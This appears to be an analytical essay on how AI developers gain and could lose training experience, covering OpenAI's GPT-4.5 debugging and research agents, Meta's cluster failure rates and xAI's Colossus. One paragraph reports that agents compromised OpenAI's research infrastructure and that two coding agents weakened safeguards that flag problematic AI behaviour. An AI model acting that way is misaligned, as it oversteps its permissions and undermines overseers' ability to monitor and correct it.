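For part of the run, the team was investigating several faults that seemed unrelated. One was a crash that happened about once every hundred or thousand steps. If each step took 20 seconds, a crash every thousand steps would happen about every five and a half hours, rare enough to be mistaken for ordinary hardware failure. The engineers had built tools to distinguish between broken hardware, corrupted data and errors in their own code, and they refused on principle to leave such a crash unexplained.

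OpenAI's team voted on the most likely cause of the problems, and the actual cause got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use. OpenAI did most of its calculations with other code and used PyTorch's functions only for a few minor operations, which may be why hardly anyone suspected them. According to Timewell, the function accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory, but only with certain data and on a rarely used path through the code. An engineer reading through the possible paths noticed that OpenAI's run used this one. Fixing the bug solved all the outstanding problems.

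These engineers had trained some of the world's largest models, but their experience did not help them guess where the bug was, and they ranked the true cause last. It probably helped them more in building good diagnostic tools and in knowing that a rare crash was worth investigating. A thief who copied the corrected code would benefit from the whole search without having to repeat it. He would still have to find the next bug himself, and his own data and code might trigger one that OpenAI never encountered.

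Watching the run also required judgement. One speaker compared it to reading tea leaves because the measurements were so noisy. Another estimated that when the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

### Repeating GPT-4 with five to ten people

During the discussion Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain a GPT-4-class model from scratch. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, estimated five to ten people. OpenAI had needed hundreds for GPT-4.5. Evidently an organization needs far fewer people to repeat training at a scale it has already mastered, though the next scale can still require most of its staff.

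Practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large saving. If GPT-4 originally took 200 people, cutting that to ten would require more than 13 doublings of experience at a progress ratio of 80%. Even a run that used ten times as much compute as everything the company had done before would add only about three and a half doublings. Most of the saving probably came from better tools, which the company had to build for the harder run and could then use on the easier one. Mishina explained the gains at Boeing's B-17 plant similarly.

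This makes Paino's estimate less reassuring for a company worried about theft, because if the experience is in the tools, someone who copies the code gets a good part of it. But Paino was making a quick guess about OpenAI's own staff, who would have its data, a working cluster, and colleagues who knew both. Five to ten strangers with the same files would first have to get the software running on different machines, which the estimate doesn't cover.

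Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives some independent support for the general pattern. According to the essay, pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating extensively documented work. Its example is Tülu 3, an openly published method for the later stages of training from the research institute Ai2. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, but the essay estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply similar methods. However, Tülu 3 used between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time, so it is weak evidence about a cluster of tens of thousands, where keeping the machines running is a large part of the job.

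Repeating training at an old scale also becomes less valuable as the leaders move on. A rival that stole the GPT-4 method just as OpenAI was finishing GPT-4.5 could have saved a lot of work and still been a generation behind. The rival might have accepted that, because the larger model was not commercially attractive. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term. OpenAI may have gained more from learning how to run such a large training job than from the model itself.

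### How OpenAI counts its agents' successes

By 2026 OpenAI was handing much of this work to agents, AI models that carry out multi-step computer tasks on their own. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), it estimated the agents' success rates at different kinds of research work, including 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that both figures cover 1 August to 18 October and count a success only if no human had to intervene.

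OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), described how the company judged success. An AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to agents, looked for evidence of how each had turned out, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. For the November comparison by task length, OpenAI updated this method, so the details may have changed.

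Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose agents took on 100 monitoring tasks, the outcome was clear in 70, and they succeeded in 55 of those. The measured success rate would be 79%, but if the other 30 were mostly unnoticed failures, the true rate would be closer to 55%. Monitoring is especially prone to this problem because a missed fault may leave no trace until much later.

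The 79% figure does not show what share of faults the agents caught, because most checks on a training run presumably find nothing wrong. If three-quarters of the tasks concerned healthy runs, an agent that always reported no fault would be right 75% of the time without catching any. OpenAI would need to publish misses and false alarms separately to show whether agents can handle the apparent faults that the GPT-4.5 team found so hard to interpret.

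The 25% figure excludes complex coding tasks that an agent finished with help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) therefore understates agents' success when it takes the figure to mean that they fail three-quarters of such tasks. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

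The gap between the two rates still fits what the team said about GPT-4.5. People can largely describe in advance how to watch a run, while code for serving models has to be correct and fast on particular hardware. Training at a new scale requires a lot of new systems code with similar demands. If agents are equally weak at writing that code, they will help more with training at an old scale than at a new one. But the tasks may also have differed in length, and OpenAI did not report a matching figure for training code.

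Any such limit may not last long. The share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not account for all of the increase. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, although they still complained about agents' research judgement.

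### Lohn's argument about digital experience

The move to agents could change what thieves can steal. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team working on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, made this argument to a US congressional commission in April. China has gained from stealing blueprints, Lohn (2026) says in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, but it would gain more from the knowledge that turns blueprints into working systems. Lohn's example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machine is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. Hackers can't copy that experience, but companies are now reorganizing their knowledge so that agents can use it, which puts more of it into digital form.

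Lohn's argument is brief and includes no measurements, but OpenAI's practice offers some support for it. Several of the company's teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Advice that an engineer once gave aloud may now exist as a written exchange between a researcher and an agent, along with the commands the agent ran and their results. OpenAI also noted less traffic on an internal channel for technical questions, but that is weaker evidence because those questions were already in writing.

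People also write instructions for agents deliberately. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that 26.6% of Codex users used "skills", which let them share instructions for complex workflows. An engineer who knows how to recover a stalled training job has a new reason to write the procedure down, because an agent can then follow it at any hour. The volume of such records is probably growing fast. By October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' usage has recently been doubling about once a month.

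Records of this kind may also slow organizational forgetting, because the agent's instructions stay when an engineer leaves. That would make an early start more valuable to the leader, since old experience would stay useful for longer, but it would also give a thief more to steal. Engineers who no longer watch loss curves themselves may lose some skill, since they will see fewer strange jumps, and they may be less ready for one that the agent doesn't recognize.

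### How well would the records fit?

The main objection to Lohn's argument is that one company's records may be of little use on another company's systems. Even OpenAI could not reuse GPT-4's stack unchanged for its next model. The PyTorch bug depended on a code path that, the engineers said, most users probably never reach. Interconnects observes that in the later stages of training, methods carried over very well to models of a different size but less easily to a different base model, the pretrained model from which the work starts. In chipmaking, too, some of what engineers learn applies only at the site where they learned it.

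The learning curve can show how much this objection matters. Suppose agents raise the share of a company's experience that exists as records from 30% to 70%, and a thief takes all the records. If only a tenth of their content fits the thief's systems, he gains the equivalent of 7% of the owner's experience instead of 3%. For a thief with no experience of his own, that would still reduce early failures by 24% at a progress ratio of 80%, because the first small amounts of experience reduce failures the most. If he already has a fifth as much experience as the owner, the extra records would reduce failures by only 5%, or by 17% if all their content fit his systems. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests that badly fitting records would mostly help beginners, while an established rival would gain much only from a company with similar systems.

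Agents may make stolen records easier to apply to a rival's own machines. In the past, a rival with a million pages of stolen incident logs needed engineers to read them and work out what applied. An agent can search the logs whenever a similar fault appears and try to adapt the remedy. The rival could also use the records to train its own agents to diagnose faults, a skill that depends less on having the same hardware than a particular alarm threshold does. No public case shows a company doing either with stolen records, so Lohn's warning is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the records would help.

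### A rival's own agents

A rival can get help from agents without stealing anything. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that publicly available models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research. In April, Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. If the same gap applied to training work, a Chinese developer's agents in October would have been roughly as good as OpenAI's were in the spring, when OpenAI's agents completed about a quarter of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. The Chinese developer's agents would probably have been less useful at first, since OpenAI's could draw on its internal tools and documents.

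Such agents could shorten the slowest part of a newcomer's learning. The Rundown AI cites an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A company with few people who have run a large cluster could have agents diagnose faults and leave the decisions to its experts. This should work best on faults that other developers have described publicly, because the models' training data may include those descriptions. Faults that arise only on the newcomer's own machines will still take time to find.

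Agents also speed up the leader. METR, the AI evaluation group where Kinniment and colleagues work, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it could not run a controlled experiment. If the estimate is about right, a rival that used agents to halve its delay might end up no closer to the leader, because the leader would be improving nearly twice as fast. A forecast of the delay therefore has to account for automation by both the rival and the leader.

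Relying on agents also creates operating problems that older experience doesn't cover. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A newcomer that left its cluster to agents would have to learn how to contain them, which the leading developers were still learning to do.

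## Meta: cluster reliability from OPT-175B to Prometheus

Meta has published failure figures for several large training runs since 2021, whereas OpenAI described its faults without counting them. Outsiders can therefore follow Meta's operating experience over a longer period than any other developer's.

### From OPT-175B to Llama 3

In late 2021 Meta began training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on about 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It later published the team's logbook. Over about two months, engineers restarted the job by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures and took more than 100 machines out of service. For each restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that looked faulty and went back to the last checkpoint. Sometimes the loss shot up, and they had to lower the learning rate and resume from an earlier checkpoint.

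Lockwood, who compiles reliability figures for large computers, puts the average time between interruptions at under 12 hours, or at most about 12,000 chip-hours. The job was running only 59% of the time. The machines were probably no less reliable than others of their kind. Meta later analysed 150 million hours of A100 use in its research clusters, and according to Crusoe, a company that rents out GPUs, a job on 1,024 chips would fail about every eight hours, or roughly every 8,200 chip-hours.

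In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the next generation of Nvidia chip. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one per 50,700 chip-hours. That interval is at least four times as long as OPT-175B's. Tom's Hardware also reports 47 planned interruptions. The job was running about 90% of the time, even though it used sixteen times as many chips as OPT-175B. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions and GPU memory another 72, according to Lockwood. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

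Meta's engineers had certainly learned a good deal in between, but they were also using a different chip, and nobody has separated the two effects. The flagship runs were only part of the engineers' experience. According to Meta (2024), its clusters were running thousands of training jobs a day for hundreds of teams. Outsiders can't calculate a progress ratio without the total chip-hours of all those jobs.

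### Behemoth: a reliable cluster and a disappointing model

Meta's next flagship run, Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s and 30 trillion word fragments of data, twice as many of each as Llama 3, according to *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026). In the spring of 2025, Meta postponed the model's release, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. By July, commentators were calling it a failure, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

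Hardware failures were probably not why Meta was unwilling to release Behemoth. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports failures in a job on about 32,000 GPUs that trained a model with two trillion weights. Both numbers match Behemoth, though the paper doesn't name the model. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight chips per server, the usual number for H100s, that is one every 83,000 chip-hours, an interval 65% longer than Llama 3's. Effective training time was between 95% and 97%. If this was Behemoth, it was Meta's most reliable large run on record.

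The causes of failure also changed. Faulty GPU computation caused 35% of the unexpected interruptions during Llama 3's training but only 7% of the 678 in the later job. Meta attributes the drop to work on specific faults and the removal of chips that misbehaved. Memory became the largest cause, at 23%, and its failure rate per chip-hour fell by only about a fifth. Some of the apparent progress may come from relabelling, because some GPUs that reported errors were counted as PCIe devices, the components that plug into a server's main internal connection. That category grew from a negligible share of interruptions to 18%.

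Software could handle most of these failures, but engineers still had to investigate corrupted calculations. Silent data corruption and other numerical errors interrupted the job 37 times. Engineers traced these interruptions to seven machines, in investigations that took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers found the server that held those weights and used diagnostic tools to confirm that it was faulty. They then wrote a program that runs identical training on different servers and compares the results. Anyone with the program can repeat the check, but someone first had to notice the lack of a good one.

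Meta's leaders responded to Behemoth mainly by hiring. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Mark Zuckerberg started a "Superintelligence" team from scratch and typically offered recruits $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what their peers earned. Chip allocation had also been part of the trouble. TBPN Digest says Meta had plenty of GPUs but had allocated them to other work, so it was late in getting computing power for frontier models.

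At least some of the people who ran the clusters stayed. Ahmed Sharif co-wrote both the 100,000-GPU paper and Meta's October 2026 account of its newest cluster, though two of the paper's 23 authors listed only other companies as their affiliation. The reorganization is therefore poor evidence of what a developer loses when its cluster engineers leave. The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis thought it could be called a relative step backwards for Meta.

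So in 2025, Meta could keep 32,000 chips running almost without interruption, but its training recipe wasn't good enough to make that worthwhile. A company in that position could use a stolen recipe much sooner than a newcomer could.

### How failures use up training time

Two quantities determine how much of a run failures waste: how often they happen and how much time each one costs. Quirk and colleagues give the settings Meta used to plan its newer clusters. The job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, takes 60 seconds to detect a fault, and needs six minutes to restart. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the cost is

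250 ÷ 2 + 60 + 360 = 545 seconds, or about 9 minutes

A job that used 40,000 chips and suffered one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours would stop every 47,000 ÷ 40,000 = 1.175 hours, or about 70 minutes. If each interruption lost 9 minutes, goodput would be 87%. With 80,000 chips, the job would stop every 35 minutes and goodput would drop to 74%. If the 40,000-chip job saved its progress only every half hour, each interruption would lose 22 minutes and goodput would be 69%.

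Dividing lost time by the number of failures shows how Meta's recovery improved. Llama 3's job stopped unexpectedly about every three hours and lost up to 10% of its time, or up to 19 minutes per failure. The 32,000-chip job stopped about every two and a half hours and lost 3% to 5% of its time, or 5 to 8 minutes per failure. For OPT-175B, the loss could have been as high as five hours per failure, although some of that time may have been lost for other reasons. Meta's gains thus came from failing less often and also from restarting faster, which a count of interruptions doesn't measure.

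One reason for the quicker recovery is a program that finds the machine holding up a stalled job. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases, and each analysis takes less than five seconds. As with the tooling at Boeing's B-17 plant, much of the experience had moved into a tool, in this case software, that a new employee could use and a thief could copy.

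This progress did not fully carry over to clusters of 100,000 chips. Meta's engineers found that a cluster of that size failed every 18 minutes, or once per 30,000 chip-hours. If each chip had been as reliable as in the 32,000-chip job, the interval would have been 50 minutes. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a cluster that large has to span several buildings, with more network equipment between them. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres and quadrupled their network capacity for a cluster of 129,000 H100s.

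Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Connecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Meta avoids most of this delay by letting the other copies of the model keep training while one recovers. The cluster holds 10 to 20 copies, so a failure temporarily removes 5% to 10% of its capacity instead of all of it. When the failed copy is ready to rejoin, it fetches the current weights from a working copy and contributes a gradient of zero for that step. After the copies exchange gradients, they all have the same weights.

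The engineers tested this before they had the machines, using a tool they built to imitate the cluster on ordinary processors. It showed that the procedure for agreeing which copies were healthy would take nine seconds at full scale, nearly half the length of a step. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds and later measured the same time on the real cluster. A newcomer with the tool could find such software problems without owning 100,000 GPUs, but the tool cannot reveal faults in the GPUs themselves.

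### Prometheus starts with failures every few seconds

Meta's next cluster, Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Lee, Bayani and colleagues at Meta report in *Inside Prometheus* (2026) that the first phase is complete and that the company plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues describe what appears to be part of Prometheus, with 83,000 Blackwell-based GB200s, in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026).

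The hardware differed in ways that affected reliability. An H100 server joins eight chips by the fastest kind of link, while the new system joins 72. Nvidia's reference design puts all 72 in one rack. Meta split them between two racks, joined by cables, because it wanted twice as much network bandwidth for each chip. The buildings had no chilled water, so every rack of chips needed two racks of cooling equipment beside it. Another company's operating manual for the same chips would not have covered this arrangement.

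Early in the first phase, Meta had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, according to ServerNews' *Tens of Thousands of NVIDIA Accelerators Stand Idle in Meta Supercluster* (2026), which relays a report by The Register. That is one interruption per 190 chip-hours or so (8,000 × 24 ÷ 1,000). At that rate, a job on 40,000 chips would have stopped every 17 seconds, before finishing a 20-second step. Over the following year, Meta cut the rate by 99%, to about 11 a day for every 8,000 chips.

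Many of the early faults came from the links between chips. The cluster has more than 600,000 of these links, and a slight loss of signal quality made them disconnect and reconnect repeatedly. Meta began monitoring the links continuously and stress-tested new systems before use to find weak ones. Power was also a problem, because tens of thousands of chips starting or stopping together can produce surges that overload the electrical equipment.

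Meta had to abandon some normal practices to manage that power. Data-centre software usually lets each rack reduce its own consumption when power runs short. In synchronous training, one slowed rack holds up all the others, so Meta lowers the power limit for every chip supplied by the same overloaded device. Ardestani and colleagues also found that consumption readings from the racks' power supplies were consistently too high, and engineers corrected them using sensors further upstream.

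### Spare chips and failed copies

Meta now runs 64 of the 72 chips in each group and keeps the other eight as spares. If a chip fails, the job still stops, but a spare takes over immediately and the rest of the group can resume. Without a spare, a single fault could take all 72 chips out of the run. Meta also confines each failure to one copy of the model, using a method its engineers had developed for 100,000 chips.

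Eight spare chips per group are more than failures alone would require. The chips sit in trays of two, so each group has four spare trays. Quirk and colleagues assume that a tray runs for 20,000 hours between failures and takes a day to repair. At those rates, only about one group in 23 would have a tray out of service at any moment. In their model, the cluster spends nearly the same share of its time on useful work with these spares (68.5%) as it would if Meta kept whole racks in reserve instead (68.8%).

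Idle chips use little power, so the working chips can use more and run about 3% faster. This makes the 64-plus-8 layout about 2% better overall than keeping whole racks in reserve. The advantage depends on shifting the power, so a copier that saw the layout in a stolen document but did not do this would end up about 1% worse off than with the reserve racks.

With these measures in place, Meta trained Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026. Lee and colleagues report more than 85% goodput in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. The average time between interruptions was about 47,000 chip-hours, and firmware fixes and other changes have since raised it to more than 54,000.

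The goodput figures probably leave out the spares, because Meta reports more than 90% for reinforcement learning, and no job can use more than 89% of its chips' time if one chip in nine is always idle. Counting the spares would reduce the 85% for pretraining to about 76%. Meta has not said how many chips the pretraining job used, and we can't work out the number from goodput alone. A goodput of 85% would fit a job of about 47,000 chips if each interruption lost 9 minutes, but the job could have had 140,000 if isolating failed copies cut the loss to 3 minutes, as it did on the earlier cluster.

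### Did new chips reset the curve?

The table gives Meta's figures in the same units. The third column is derived from the second, and several entries are calculated from published rates.

| Training run or cluster | Chip-hours per interruption | Interruptions a day per 8,000 chips | Reported productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, about 1,000 A100s | under 12,000 | over 16 | 59% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 50,700 | 3.8 | 90% |
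| Probably Behemoth, 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| 100,000-GPU cluster | 30,000 | 6.4 | 44%, later 80% |
| Prometheus, early | 190 | 1,000 | not reported |
| Prometheus, training Muse Wonder | 47,000 | 4.1 | over 85% |
| Prometheus, after further fixes | over 54,000 | under 3.6 | not reported |

Meta seems to have lost its reliability gains when it moved to the new hardware, then needed a year's work to get back to the level of Llama 3. No plausible difference in definitions could explain the drop from 50,000 chip-hours to 190.

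The recovery is harder to judge, partly because Llama 3 is a low standard. Before it switched, Meta had reached 83,000 chip-hours per interruption on a 32,000-GPU job, and Prometheus is still about a third below that. The target for Prometheus, according to ServerNews, is two interruptions a day per 8,000 chips, or roughly 100,000 chip-hours per interruption, which would be only slightly better than the older job.

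However, a GB200 does more work per hour than an H100. Ardestani and colleagues put its performance per watt at twice the H100's, and they found that the cluster did the most work when each chip was limited to 960 watts, 80% of its maximum power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Each GB200 would then do about 2.7 times as much work as an H100, and 47,000 chip-hours on Prometheus would equal about 129,000 on H100s. Meta had therefore already passed its old record for training completed per interruption.

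The two figures may also define an interruption differently. The 50,700 for Llama 3 leaves out planned stops, and including them would lower it to 45,600. Meta doesn't say whether the Prometheus figure includes them. ServerNews describes an interruption as almost any fault that forces the job back to its last checkpoint. It is unclear whether Meta counts a failure that stops one copy while the others continue, and that choice could affect the figure far more than planned stops do.

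Meta's own numbers for Prometheus are also inconsistent. Eleven interruptions a day per 8,000 chips is one per 17,500 chip-hours, but Meta also gives a figure of one per 47,000. The lower figure may be older, or may cover every job on the cluster instead of only the training of Muse Wonder. Until Meta explains the difference, the 99% reduction is safer to use than the 250-fold improvement that comes from dividing 47,000 by 190.

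Faults that slow a job without stopping it are missing from all these counts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes how a connection inside a server can fall to less than a tenth of its normal speed without reporting an error. ByteDance reports explicit and implicit failures separately, so its totals are hard to compare with Meta's. Definitions of productive time also vary. According to notes by Lockwood, Meta's staff called the definition "open to interpretation depending on context" in a study of the company's research clusters.

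Even with consistent counts, the fall from 1,000 to 11 would not give a usable learning curve, because the result depends heavily on a starting date that Meta has not published. If Meta's experience with the new chips began with one day on 8,000 of them and ended with a year on 83,000, its cumulative chip-hours would have doubled about 12 times, and the progress ratio would be 68%. If the count of 1,000 a day instead dates from the end of the first week, chip-hours would have doubled only 9 times, and the ratio would be 60%.

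Some of the improvement also came from sources other than Meta's own learning. Stress tests give a one-time gain by removing weak parts, and firmware for the chips may come from their maker. Rapid early gains also seem to be common with immature hardware. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on a cluster of roughly 2,000 newly introduced chips, reports that the share of chips available for work rose from 86.3% to 98.3% between March and August 2025 as engineers automated the detection and removal of faults. The unavailable share therefore fell to about an eighth of its starting level.

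As far as the public record shows, not every new generation begins as badly as Prometheus did. Meta's published figures improved from A100s to H100s, but the Llama 3 count covers 54 days of a mature run, and the first weeks on H100s could have been just as troublesome. The evidence for a reset therefore comes from only one change of hardware, which also brought a new rack design and groups nine times as large.

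Knowledge of particular faults seems to have carried over poorly, as some of Lockheed's experience did between versions of its airliner. Meta's methods for isolating a failed copy carried over much better. Likewise, a thief who took Meta's H100 records in 2024 and then bought GB200s would have had little use for the old fault statistics, but the recovery software might still have saved months once adapted.

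In July 2025, TBPN Digest expected the Ohio cluster to be ready for training in the third quarter. Muse Spark came out the following April, so even with such a bad start Meta needed no more than about nine months to get a finished model from the new hardware. A newcomer that bought the same chips at the same time, without Meta's engineers and tools, would probably need longer. One that bought them a year later could start with the corrected firmware and might avoid the thousand interruptions a day.

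## xAI: how quickly a new company reached frontier-scale training

A newcomer without Meta's engineers and tools can reach the frontier quickly. When Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, it had no cluster and had never trained a model. In less than two years, it built one of the world's largest clusters and released Grok 3, which it compared with OpenAI's best models. Nobody has shown that it used stolen training methods.

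### From the first model to Colossus 2

xAI released a preview of its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 and called it the best it could do with two months of training. The following year it built its first large cluster, Colossus, in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. NVIDIA (2024) reported that the cluster had 100,000 GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that the building and the computer together took 122 days.

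Training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. According to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years*, the 19 days cover only the time from setting up the hardware to first using it for training, though people often quote them as the time it took to build Colossus. It is also unclear when the 122 days began. Fortune (2024) reported on 3 September that Colossus was running and that xAI had chosen the site only in June, but 122 days before that report was early May, so work must have started before the public announcement.

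xAI then doubled the cluster. By September 2025 it had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They called it the largest fully operational cluster that could work as a single machine, leaving aside Google, which trains across several sites.

By then xAI was building Colossus 2 nearby. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus gives the rated power of the company's AI computers as 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 a year later and 1.0 in March 2026. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 670,000 chips in September 2026. A week later, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) put the planned total at nearly 1.44 million. Subtracting the 660,000 still to be added leaves about 780,000 already in place, so the two counts must differ in what they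 include.

| Model | Release | Months after founding | Chips | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 8 | before Colossus | xAI called it a very early test version |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 23 | about 200,000 in Colossus | xAI claimed it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini-high |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 28 | about 230,000 in Colossus | xAI claimed it beat rival models |
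| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 40 | tens of thousands of GB300s used | Musk compared it with Anthropic's Opus models |

For Grok 3 and Grok 4, the table gives the size of the whole cluster. The number of chips that ran a single pretraining job at once matters more for operating experience, but xAI has not disclosed it. Colossus still had 100,000 chips in late October 2024, less than four months before Grok 3 came out. Grok 4.5 used only a fraction of the chips the company owned. SpaceX says it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but that figure is the total for both sites, and no released model is known to have used all of it.

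### How good the models were

The claims for Grok 3 came from xAI, and an OpenAI employee objected to one of its comparisons. xAI's graph included results for which Grok 3 had answered each question 64 times and xAI had taken the most common answer, but the results for o3-mini-high did not use this method. Even without that advantage, Grok 3 was competitive enough for OpenAI staff to dispute the comparison, 15 months after xAI had only an early test version of a model.

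SpaceX claims more broadly that within two years of its first release, Grok reached frontier level on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, and that other leading developers took longer. This is a single benchmark that the company chose. xAI also had a latecomer's advantage, like the later shipyards, because it could read what others had published. Its shorter timetable therefore doesn't mean that its engineers learned faster than OpenAI's had.

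xAI also learned from its competitors' finished products. Musk acknowledged in court in April 2026 that the company had partly distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had used their output to train Grok. Distillation can raise a model's test scores considerably, but it gives engineers no practice in keeping 100,000 chips running. Grok's standing therefore probably overstates how much xAI had learned about large-scale training.

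xAI's models did not keep up with the best in every field. Futurism's *Back to One* quotes Musk saying in 2026 that Grok was "currently behind in coding". It also reports that staff were worried about gaps in Grok's training data, which more chips would not have fixed.

### What shortened the path

xAI was a new company with experienced staff. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, had worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI, Microsoft and Tesla. Kyle Kosic joined from OpenAI in May 2023 and went back there in June 2024, while Colossus was still under construction. xAI therefore started with people who had seen how leading developers train models, and a stolen training recipe would leave out that kind of knowledge. Nobody knows how much time their experience saved, because nobody can observe the same company with inexperienced staff.

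xAI's hardware was fairly ordinary, apart from its quantity. According to Lockwood, xAI used standard boards with eight GPUs each and bought half its racks from Supermicro and half from Dell. The GPUs were of the same generation that Meta used for Llama 3, so other customers had already encountered many of their faults. If xAI had started with hardware as new as that in Meta's Prometheus, its first year might have gone much worse.

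Suppliers also did part of the work. NVIDIA says it built Colossus together with xAI, and its network equipment was central to the design. NVIDIA had good reason to help, because a record-breaking cluster is good advertising for its products. The server makers' role is less certain. Lockwood found it unclear what Dell and Supermicro had contributed to the construction. In *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, Kennedy credits Supermicro with helping to build it, but Supermicro sponsored that account. Other companies can also buy help from suppliers, though perhaps they would not get as much attention.

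Musk's other businesses helped xAI get chips when they were scarce. Fortune reports that xAI drew on Tesla's supply, and that Musk had pledged to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on NVIDIA hardware for Tesla alone in 2024. An unknown start-up with the same engineers would probably have waited longer for its first 100,000 GPUs.

Much of xAI's speed, however, came from getting a building and power quickly. Musk was told that a new data centre would take 18 to 24 months, so xAI took over an empty building. The site's grid connection could supply only 8 of the 150 megawatts the first cluster needed, so the company brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. These shortcuts overcame physical shortages, as the German uranium did for the Soviet bomb project, but they are weak evidence of how fast people can learn to run a cluster.

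The same caution applies to Colossus 2, which came online in 91 days, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). That is 25% less time than the first cluster took, which would correspond to a learning curve with a progress ratio of 75%. However, two projects are too few to establish a curve, and the two day counts may not cover the same stages.

A better measure of operating experience is the time from the first training on Colossus to the release of Grok 3. This took five to seven months, depending on whether the count starts at the announcement in September 2024 or the first use of the chips in July. In that time xAI had to stabilize the cluster, train the model and prepare it for release, while also doubling the cluster's size. Meta had far more experience but less mature hardware, and it took up to nine months to get a finished model from Prometheus.

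Cluster size may explain part of this. A cluster of 100,000 chips can run as many chip-hours in nine days as Meta's Llama 3 run did in 54 days. Faults that occur once a month on a small cluster occur every few days on a large one, so engineers get more practice at fixing them. But a larger cluster doesn't speed up some lessons, such as how to fix a fault that appears only in the sixth week of a run.

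### How much of the computing power was useful

xAI paid for its speed partly by using its chips badly. The Information reported that its model FLOPs utilization was around 11% over several weeks, according to a person who had seen an internal memo, at a time when it had about 500,000 GPUs. This measure compares the arithmetic that training actually needs with the most the chips could do:

utilization = calculations the model requires per second ÷ maximum calculations the chips can perform per second

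A job can have 95% goodput but only 11% utilization if its chips spend most of every step waiting for data. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40% utilization, but that 11% was appallingly low.

At 11% utilization, 500,000 chips do as much useful arithmetic as about 137,000 chips at 40%, or 183,000 at 30%. So xAI may have had one of the industry's largest chip fleets and still done less useful arithmetic than a competitor with half as many chips.

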